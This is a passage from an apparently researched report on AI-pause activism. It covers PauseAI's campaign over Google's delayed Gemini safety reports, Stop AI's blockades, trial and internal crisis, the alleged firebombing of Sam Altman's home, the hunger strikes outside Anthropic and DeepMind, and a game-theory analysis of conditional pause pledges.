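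PauseAI's best argument concerns the eighth commitment, the promise to explain what part outsiders play. For 34 days Google explained nothing, and for four months after that it said only that unnamed outsiders had been involved. In Google's defence, the commitment sets no deadline, does not require names, mentions governments only as an example and does not oblige a company to answer journalists. "Explicitly violated" is therefore too strong, because Google could always say that the explanation was still to come. But a promise to explain does little good if the company can wait five months and then give its explanation to a magazine.

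The other two sets of promises don't change the result much. Nolan and Kahn thought the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model, but those set no deadline either.

People who worry about AI risk disagreed about the charge too. After TIME's article appeared, one critic argued online that Google might not have broken any commitment, because it had promised to report publicly without specifying when. The critic added that Meta and xAI were doing far worse, and that campaigners should not focus on public release because most of the risk comes from how companies use models internally.

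A defender of the letter replied that the background document was more exact than the letter itself. In the defender's view, the main objection to the report's month-long delay was that, together with UK AISI's late access, it pointed to a lack of thorough testing before release. The critic then accepted that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but did not consider those commitments very important.

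This argument was partly about emphasis. The letter led with the missing report, which anyone could verify, while its defender cared more about missing tests, for which there was only indirect evidence. Another participant pointed out that people naturally take a promise to report as a promise to report in time to be useful. A practical objection to demanding a report on release day was that companies might rush their tests to meet the deadline. The letter's second demand, that Google publish a timeline, allows for this because it doesn't specify how short the timeline should be.

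### Google's reporting record since then

If the campaign changed Google's behaviour, later models should have come with faster reports and named testers. The record up to Gemini 4 looks like this:

| Model | Public access | Time until safety report | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days (short card), 34 days (detailed results) | Unnamed in the card, named to TIME on day 157 |
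| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Same day (card) | Not established |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day (card), at most 12 days (full report) | Unnamed in the report, three named on day 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No separate full report listed by July 2026 | Not established |
| Gemini 3.5 | May 2026 | No separate full report listed by July 2026 | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None at first, selected partners from 30 September 2026 | Full report in October | Report covers outside testing, names not established |
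| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced 28 October 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The clearest improvement is in how soon Google publishes safety documents. The wait for a first one fell from 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to none for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about new models, listed a model card among the documents that Google released with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The fuller report is dated only November, so it came no more than 12 days later. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is also dated the day paying subscribers first got that model, a month after the protest and four weeks before the letter.

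Google also gave a fuller account of outside testing. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests that independent groups ran, using their own methods, on an earlier, similar version of the model. The groups found that it might save time for technically trained people seeking chemical or biological weapons, but gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes hindered them. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.

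The report still did not name these groups. Google wrote of "third party evaluator(s)", so readers could not tell how many there were. The report did name Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a separate trial of how much AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work. A reader commenting on the newsletter of thezvi, who reviews safety reports in detail, complained that without names nobody could verify that the testers were reputable.

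In a blog post on 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, the same three organisations it had named to TIME in August, among the experts testing its models, "including Gemini 3". Google had begun to name some testers in public, but it had not disclosed which of them tested what, or when. The protesters' third demand required it to disclose both.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed only one full report, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had come out in February, and Google presented the Gemini 3.5 models at its developer conference in the spring, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust* (2026). Google also summarises its safety results in model cards, so the missing full reports don't mean that it published nothing. Their absence is consistent with the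 policy Google announced in April 2025 of one full report per model family. Bankston warned at the time that later versions adapted for particular uses could behave quite differently from the original. PauseAI's second demand was for a timeline covering every model.

Google also did not settle what counts as deployment. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it said it tests a new frontier model for severe dangers for its "first external deployment", which makes it harder to use a version's experimental status as an excuse. But product names can still obscure when a model has reached the public. thezvi explained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that an upgraded Deep Think mode Google opened to Ultra subscribers turned out to be a configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

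Comparing Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 2.5 Pro is not straightforward, because Google did not launch Argon to the public. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that only a small group of cybersecurity partners would have access. Google published a blog post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) is dated the same month and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Two weeks after the blog post, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another frontier model.

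Google's handling of Argon, a powerful model, was much closer to what the protesters had wanted in 2025 than its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google at first withheld Argon from the public and gave a government early access. But it was the US government, and Google said it restricted the model because hackers might misuse it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

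### Whether the campaign made the difference

The protest could not have caused most of what Google published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google released the first model card 75 days before the protest and the detailed results 63 days before it. Pressure from reporters and outside experts, which began at the start of April, is a more likely cause. Google had also told Fortune, before it first replied to the protesters, that it intended to publish a full report for each model family, as it later did for Gemini 3 Pro.

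The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, between the protest and the letter. They require the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Gemini 3 Pro report mentions Google's "systemic risk assessment", so the company probably had European regulators in mind as well as British critics. Google was also working more closely with the British government, and AISI has announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

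Another reason for caution is that PauseAI chose this case because the report was late, and a company that has been unusually slow once will often be quicker the next time, even if nobody complains. As a rough comparison, xAI was even slower with Grok 4 but kept publishing safety documents afterwards, although PauseAI UK had not organised a protest or a letter against it. xAI had other critics, however, so this shows only that a company can improve without this particular campaign.

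The evidence is stronger that the letter got Google to disclose more about its testing. In April, the company would not tell Fortune whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, when TIME was preparing an article about the letter, Google named three outside testers and admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release. TIME might have got the same answers without the letter, but it had no obvious reason to return to a five-month-old model before 60 politicians signed the letter.

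## Blockades, arrests and the fear of violence: Stop AI from 2024

In the summer of 2025, while PauseAI was asking Google DeepMind for safety reports, members of Stop AI were awaiting trial in San Francisco for blocking OpenAI's doors. Both groups fear that AI will cause human extinction, but only Stop AI is willing to break the law to prevent it. Its blockades led to a jury trial and a short jail sentence. They also drew the whole movement into an argument about violence, after one of Stop AI's founders disappeared amid alleged threats to OpenAI's staff and after a man who had used both groups' online forums allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman.

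### Why Stop AI formed

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI after splitting from PauseAI US over law-breaking. In November 2025, PauseAI US said its leaders had refused to let the two men carry out "illegal direct actions", such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and that it had not worked with Stop AI since the group began.

PauseAI US says its mission is to "deliver a moral message, never a threat". It makes volunteers sign an agreement to remain non-violent and follow the law. Before a protest, organisers consult the authorities and the site's security guards, and assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. They also check the signs and turn away any with words or pictures, such as blood, that someone might take as a hint of violence.

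Stop AI calls itself "committed to the principles and the practice of nonviolence", but it does not promise to obey the law. It also wants a permanent ban rather than a pause because, as Kirchner said in an interview quoted in KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, nobody can prove that something smarter than people "will stay safe forever". If he was right, PauseAI's pause would never end either, so the two groups' demands are closer than their slogans suggest, and tactics better explain the split between them.

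Kirchner also thought that PauseAI worried too much about looking extreme. In a 2024 Stop AI press release, he said that both PauseAI and stopping AGI altogether might seem radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public.

Stop AI was tiny and, according to KQED, consisted mostly of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, had moved from Seattle. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami and had been breaking the law in protest for years. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion. Wynd Kaufmyn, the third member charged alongside them, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

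### Blocking OpenAI's doors

The first blockades took place in autumn 2024. According to Stop AI's notice about the resulting court case, protesters blocked the road in front of OpenAI's Third Street building on 12 September and the entrance to its Florida Street office on 24 September and 21 October. Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to stand trial on 6 January 2025, but they expected a delay.

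They were still facing those charges when Stop AI returned to Third Street on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles, and he, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front. OpenAI called the police. According to the SF District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

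The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can't have delayed much work on AGI. It was more useful to the protesters as a way to get a trial. The three defendants readily admitted what they had done, and told KQED that they were going to court to raise awareness of the danger. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of "normal people" had considered whether AI might cause human extinction.

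### The subpoena

In early November 2025, a member of the defence team walked up to Altman on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served him with a subpoena, an order to testify at the trial. Altman was appearing with Steve Kerr, the coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team. Stop AI said the man who served the subpoena was its public defender. Reichstadter wanted Altman to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

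The subpoena made national headlines but did not bring Altman to court. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss it, and on 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. Kirchner did not appear in court that day, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. The court quashed the subpoena in December. Members of Stop AI blamed this on Kirchner's absence from a hearing where the subpoena was to be discussed, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*.

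Reichstadter, who had staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic that autumn, announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI even though a judge had ordered him to stay away. Police arrested him there on 4 December. The trial was due to start the next day, but the court postponed it until 29 January.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. On the morning of her first appearance in 2026, about 20 members, most of them in red, held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. The only news outlet to come was the local magazine Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

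Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. In California the accused must also show, among other things, that the danger was imminent and that no adequate legal alternative existed. Kaufmyn had said that she and her co-defendants saw a "credible risk of human extinction" within one to three years. Experts disagree widely about that risk, so it was hard to prove that the danger was imminent. It may have been even harder to prove that there was no adequate legal alternative, because PauseAI US was holding lawful protests and lobbying Congress.

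Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the open letter of March 2023, testified for the defence. But the jury did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report whose headline means "First in the world". The jurors convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
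- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the first of these. Mishaan said the judge did so "because of first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of speech and assembly.

The verdict surprised Kaufmyn, given Russell's testimony, and she said it made her "disappointed in humans". Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, saw it as a message that protesters may not "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Both probably read too much into the verdict. The jurors could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still concluded that chaining a door was no way to prevent the danger, or that Kaufmyn had lawful ways to protest.

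She had faced up to a year in jail. The judge gave her 14 days, of which she would serve about seven because each day in jail counted as two, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to keep at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order.

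Kaufmyn's jail term, which was due to start on 14 August, drew coverage from farther away than the start of her trial had. ynet covered it in Israel, and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) described her case as the first conviction for anti-AI activity anywhere, which is difficult to verify. Both headlines gave her age, and the jailing of a 69-year-old teacher is easier to report than a dispute about the alignment problem.

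By then Stop AI was shifting its protests towards government, which PauseAI had targeted since 2023. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group had started to demonstrate outside City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's board of supervisors, whom she knew from her time as a labour organiser. However, a city board cannot impose the international ban that Stop AI wants.

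Other activists also risked arrest. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on 10 August, four days before Kaufmyn was due in jail.

### Kirchner's disappearance

Stop AI's crisis began in the week of 17 November 2025. The group says Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to its funds. The member was Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, one of the group's leaders. Kirchner also made statements "renouncing nonviolence", which made Hall fear that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against people working at AI companies.

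Stop AI says it kept Kirchner away from the money, expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. Members met him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge it publicly. They were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November and did not think he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat.

All three defendants were supposed to speak at a press conference on the courthouse steps at eight the next morning. Shortly before four that morning, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI, according to The Atlantic. Members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty.

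Just before eleven, someone called 911 about a man allegedly threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. According to an internal message quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the man, formerly of Stop AI, had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company circulated photographs of him and advised staff to take off their badges before leaving and avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

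The more alarming claims remain unproven. In a police radio recording, an officer or dispatcher alleged that Kirchner might have bought weapons, and Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* reported an allegation that he had threatened to shoot OpenAI employees. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and no attack followed. The warrant for Kirchner's arrest was for missing a court date in the trespassing case, not for the alleged threats.

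Hall spent weeks searching for Kirchner in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area. He told SFGATE he feared both that Kirchner might turn to violence and that he might come to harm. Kaufmyn told The Atlantic that her colleague "had the weight of the world on his shoulders". At the press conference before her trial, she turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

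Stop AI's response was better than its public statement. The group went to the police, alerted security staff at the main AI companies and named one of its own founders, even though this did it some harm. But it ended the statement by telling Kirchner, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear an attack at work. The same reader objected to Stop AI's assurance that Kirchner had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from", and thought he should never work on AI issues again. Another replied that the group presumably meant he had not yet seriously hurt anyone.

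It is also hard to tell who speaks for Stop AI. In April 2026 the group said it had removed both of its founders in 2025. Yet one of them, Reichstadter, spoke at its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as its best-known current activist. Expulsion from such an informal group may have little practical effect.

### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) notes that the federal complaint named neither Altman nor OpenAI, but both confirmed they were the targets.

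Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he struck the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair and said he would kill anyone inside. According to the complaint, officers found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document opposed AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

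He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. He also faces state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" and said Moreno-Gama had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI, according to the Associated Press (2026). In July, Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a normal prosecution, but his lawyers were not requesting it at that stage. ABC7 San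 Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives 19 August as the date of his preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. The prosecutors' claims about his motive are still allegations.

Police also considered whether he had help. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and it doesn't point to any protest group.

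Barr (2026) reported in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that gunfire struck Altman's house within days of the firebomb. Police had already arrested Moreno-Gama by then. The shots alone do not show that whoever fired them cared about AI.

### What connected the suspect to the groups

Moreno-Gama's known links to the protest groups are online. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which many peaceful campaigners might also have written.

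He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI said that he received a firm yes and stopped posting several months before the attack he is charged with.

Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Holly Elmore told Fortune that the Discord server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising, and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". Most of this account comes from the groups, which have an interest in distancing themselves from him. But police and prosecutors have not publicly alleged that either group encouraged or helped him.

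Elmore was travelling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and faced questions about the firebomb after landing. PauseAI US had made volunteers sign pledges and checked placards for blood, partly to avoid being associated with violence, yet reporters still asked it to answer for a man it said it barely knew. Researchers who study the "radical flank effect" examine whether a movement's radicals help or harm its moderates in the longer run.

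### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the campaigners share responsibility. She argues that people who keep saying extinction is imminent should not be surprised when a young, anxious follower takes extreme action, though she doesn't accuse Elmore of advocating violence. She pointed Fortune to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and urges activists to grasp how little time is left. She also saw the OpenAI lockdown of November 2025 as a warning that the movement had ignored.

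Kirchner is the best evidence for her case. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes him as saying, in the press release for the event he missed, that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of the people he loved and everyone else. He had previously said he would find life "not worth living" if AI took over people's jobs and scientific discoveries. Kaufmyn, who remained committed to non-violence, put the same pressure on her listeners when she told them to imagine believing what she did and asked, "what would you do?"

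The necessity defence excuses a small crime because the danger is enormous, and someone who accepts that reasoning may wonder whether it also excuses crimes worse than trespassing. Non-violent campaigners need a further reason to rule out assault, either that violence is wrong whatever the stakes or that it would make a ban less likely. PauseAI's code of conduct relies on the second reason, which may not convince someone who has lost faith in protest.

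Critics have less evidence in Moreno-Gama's case. His forum post about midnight resembles the documentary's title, but midnight has been a common image for the end of the world since atomic scientists created the Doomsday Clock in 1947. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, the campaigners' language may have shaped his choice of target without causing his violence. Taken far enough, the critics' argument would also discourage any frightening warning, even a true one. Altman once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us", and Kaufmyn gave that remark as one of her reasons for blocking his company's doors.

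Organisers reply that open, non-violent groups make violence less likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Fortune that the attack made the group's work more important because the group gives people "something other than violence to do". Stop AI can also point to its rule against discussing violence and to its warning about Kirchner. If he had been acting alone, perhaps nobody would have known him well enough to call the police.

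But Kirchner's case also counts against Sizemore's argument. He had helped found a non-violent group and spent more than a year blocking doors and preparing for a trial. According to Futurism, he grew angry that these efforts were not achieving enough, quickly enough. Peaceful protest may have frustrated him rather than given him an outlet for his frustration.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He distinguishes people who would destroy technology by force from those who want regulation or a pause, and recommends engaging with the latter. He cites the Luddites, early nineteenth-century English textile workers who he says turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery. The comparison supports listening to protesters, but it does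 not show that a non-violent group can restrain someone who no longer believes anyone is listening.

Neither side can show what would have happened otherwise. Weiss-Blatt would need evidence that people who hear warnings of extinction become violent more often than similar people who do not, and Sizemore would need to know how many angry people Stop AI has kept from violence. One missing man and one untried defendant are too little evidence for either claim. The groups' conduct is easier to judge, because both prohibited violence before anyone was accused of it and Stop AI reported its own founder to the police.

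## Hunger strikes and the demand for a conditional pause, September 2025 to spring 2026

On 1 September 2025, three days after PauseAI UK published the politicians' letter to Demis Hassabis, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Within about a week, two men were doing the same outside Google DeepMind in London. The London strikers wanted Hassabis to make a conditional pause pledge, which would require DeepMind to stop only if its rivals stopped too. He did not make it. In March 2026, after the strikes had ended, a new campaign called Stop the AI Race took the demand to three other companies.

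### Three fasts in two cities

Reichstadter ate his last meal before the strike on the evening of 31 August, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). The next day he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard on Howard Street and began taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had co-founded Stop AI, but UnHerd reports that he left the group in August after internal disputes. He was awaiting trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. In 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

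In a statement posted online as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers and staff to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and do everything they could to end the race to AGI. He gave the Standard three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day, he gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and said he would fast until he got one. The Standard wrote that Reichstadter, like the London strikers, wanted a halt if other companies also paused, but his statement doesn't include that condition.

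One commenter on Reichstadter's statement thought Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals made it a better target. The commenter argued that many Anthropic employees worry about AI risk, so a starving man at the entrance might start an argument inside the company, and that Amodei had warned of the danger so publicly that he would look inconsistent if he were responsible for any action against the strike. Reichstadter seems to have thought similarly. He retold the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

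Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his strike outside DeepMind around 5 September. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined him on the third day, according to the magazine Dazed. By day four, Trazzi was getting tired from climbing stairs. He later fainted. On 11 September, after about a week without food, he announced that he had stopped on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet was still fasting on 13 September, when Reichstadter coached him on vitamins and electrolytes over a video call. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, until about the end of the month.

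According to UnHerd, neither company responded publicly. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, his introduction to a 22-minute documentary he released in January 2026, Trazzi says that DeepMind employees supported the protest internally, but he doesn't say how many. Business Insider, Futurism, The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News covered the three men's protest.

### Could a hunger strike move a company?

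Many of the sharpest critics shared the strikers' fears. One reader, commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, argued that a hunger strike can work either by attracting attention or by coercing its target. The reader ruled out coercion and expected the strike to attract attention only from people who already agreed. Believing it would do little except harm Reichstadter and encourage imitators, the reader reported the post to the forum's moderators.

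A fast coerces a company only if its managers believe that the striker might die and that the public would blame them. Critics told Trazzi that DeepMind could ignore him if he was not willing to die. If he was willing, they argued, the movement would lose a capable campaigner, and DeepMind would still have good reason to refuse, because giving in would invite more such threats. Trazzi did not present his fast as a threat to starve himself to death, and Sheremet reportedly planned to fast for three weeks at most. Reichstadter came closer to coercion by making a meeting with Amodei the condition for ending his strike, but he stopped without any public reply from Anthropic.

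Some critics also thought a hunger strike was unfair to its target, because it makes the target look like a villain for refusing a demand, whatever the demand's merits. Trazzi answered that he had never called Hassabis a villain, and that he was asking for a statement Hassabis could easily make, given what Hassabis had already said about safety.

The danger to health was harder to dismiss. Trazzi said he was monitoring his condition and that medics were nearby, but he fainted within a week. Critics worried even more that people in despair might use the fear of extinction to justify hurting themselves. Trazzi hoped others would follow his example and was pleased when Sheremet joined him, but strikers cannot check the health or state of mind of everyone who copies them.

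In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, Reichstadter defended personal sacrifice by citing the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama. Police arrested thousands of schoolchildren who were marching against segregation, and he argued that this changed how the country saw the issue. But Americans could see segregation, and the police violence that upheld it, on television. A fast over a future danger shows people how frightened the striker is, but it doesn't show them why they should be frightened too.

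The critics underestimated how much attention the hunger strikes would get, since the coverage went well beyond sympathetic forums. It is unknown whether the coverage persuaded anyone. Another forum user, who had reviewed research on large non-violent protests, was about 90% confident that such protests work but very unsure whether the finding applied to hunger strikes.

### What Hassabis has said about a pause

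Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Companies usually object that a pause would hand the lead to less careful rivals. A conditional pledge removes that objection because the company would have to stop only if its major rivals also agreed to stop.

Hassabis had raised the same objection when explaining why he didn't sign the open letter of March 2023. He thought a six-month halt by the signatories was pointless unless the whole world joined, including China, and somebody monitored it. He also feared that a long moratorium could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and a lone programmer at home might have the power of a data centre by the time it ended. The conditional pledge does not address this second concern. PauseAI's suggestion that governments consider limits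 on hardware is one of the few proposals that does.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed of scientists working together as AGI came close.

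Hassabis's answer was close to what Trazzi had wanted, but it did not commit DeepMind to anything. Chang had asked what Hassabis would advocate in a hypothetical situation, not what DeepMind would do. There is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted the question or the answer. Hassabis said he was already on record with his hopes for collaboration.

Hassabis and Amodei also appeared together at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei he could just slow down, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the race would be "between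 me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

One of them also said that taking longer "would be better for the world". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes the remark to Amodei, while the Forum's transcript, made by speech-recognition software, attributes it to Hassabis. Beddoes ended the exchange by saying, "Well, you guys could do something about that."

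By July 2026 Hassabis had a more definite proposal. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and he wanted frontier companies to coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. That would give an outside body a say in when to slow down, whereas Trazzi had asked for a promise that Hassabis could make on his own.

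### Would the pledge work?

Suppose there are only two AI companies, A and B, and each must choose to pause or race. The table gives invented payoffs for A, with higher numbers for results A prefers. B's payoffs mirror A's. The two columns differ only in how much a company gains by racing while its rival pauses.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a stag hunt | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
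|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 4 | 4 |
| Race | Pause | 3 | 5 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | Race | 0 | 0 |

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to chase a hare. Here A would rather pause with B than race alone, because pausing together is worth 4 to A and racing alone is worth 3. But if A expects B to race, it will race too, because racing is then worth 2 and pausing 0. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better once *p* is above two thirds. A believable pledge from either one can raise the other's confidence past that point.

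In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. Even if A were certain that B would keep its word, A would break its own to get 5 instead of 4. Both companies know this about each other, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 4.

Inspections and penalties can change that. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a company that secretly races during a pause, and the penalty is worth 4. The expected penalty is 2, which cuts the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Pledges can then help, because a company that expects the others to pause does better by pausing too. Inspections and penalties only deter cheating if there is both a chance of detection and a punishment for those caught.

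Transformer described the chief executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same term. But companies would behave the same way in a stag hunt, which differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that each company would stop racing if it were sure that all the others had stopped.

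That depends partly on how much a lead is worth. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, which suggests that a company racing alone could profit enormously. It also depends on how dangerous executives think their own next models are. If they believe a company racing alone might lose control of its AI, they would see doing so as a threat to themselves too. Finally, cheating would gain a company little if rivals noticed and resumed work within a few weeks. Inspectors could watch the data centres that large training runs need, but a company could improve its algorithms during a pause without anyone outside knowing.

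Executives' statements are weak evidence here, because a company that planned to cheat would also say it wanted everyone to pause. Amodei's remarks at Davos imply that he sees the situation between Anthropic and DeepMind as something like a stag hunt, and the one between the United States and China as closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, pledges between American companies could help only after someone had resolved the dilemma with China.

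If every company promises to pause once the others have paused, they can all keep racing forever without breaking their word, because each is waiting for the rest. Trazzi's original version of the pledge avoids this because it would take effect once all the companies had agreed. It would still need a starting date and a definition of what has to stop. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) records that by July 2026, Stop the AI Race was asking companies to pause if every other major lab "credibly" did the same. The word "credibly" implies that a promise alone may not be enough, but leaves open who would judge whether a pause is credible.

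### Companies that never pledge

If a third company keeps racing, A and B can both pause and still end up in the table's bottom row. Pledging to pause only if every major company does protects them from this, but it also means that no company pauses if one refuses.

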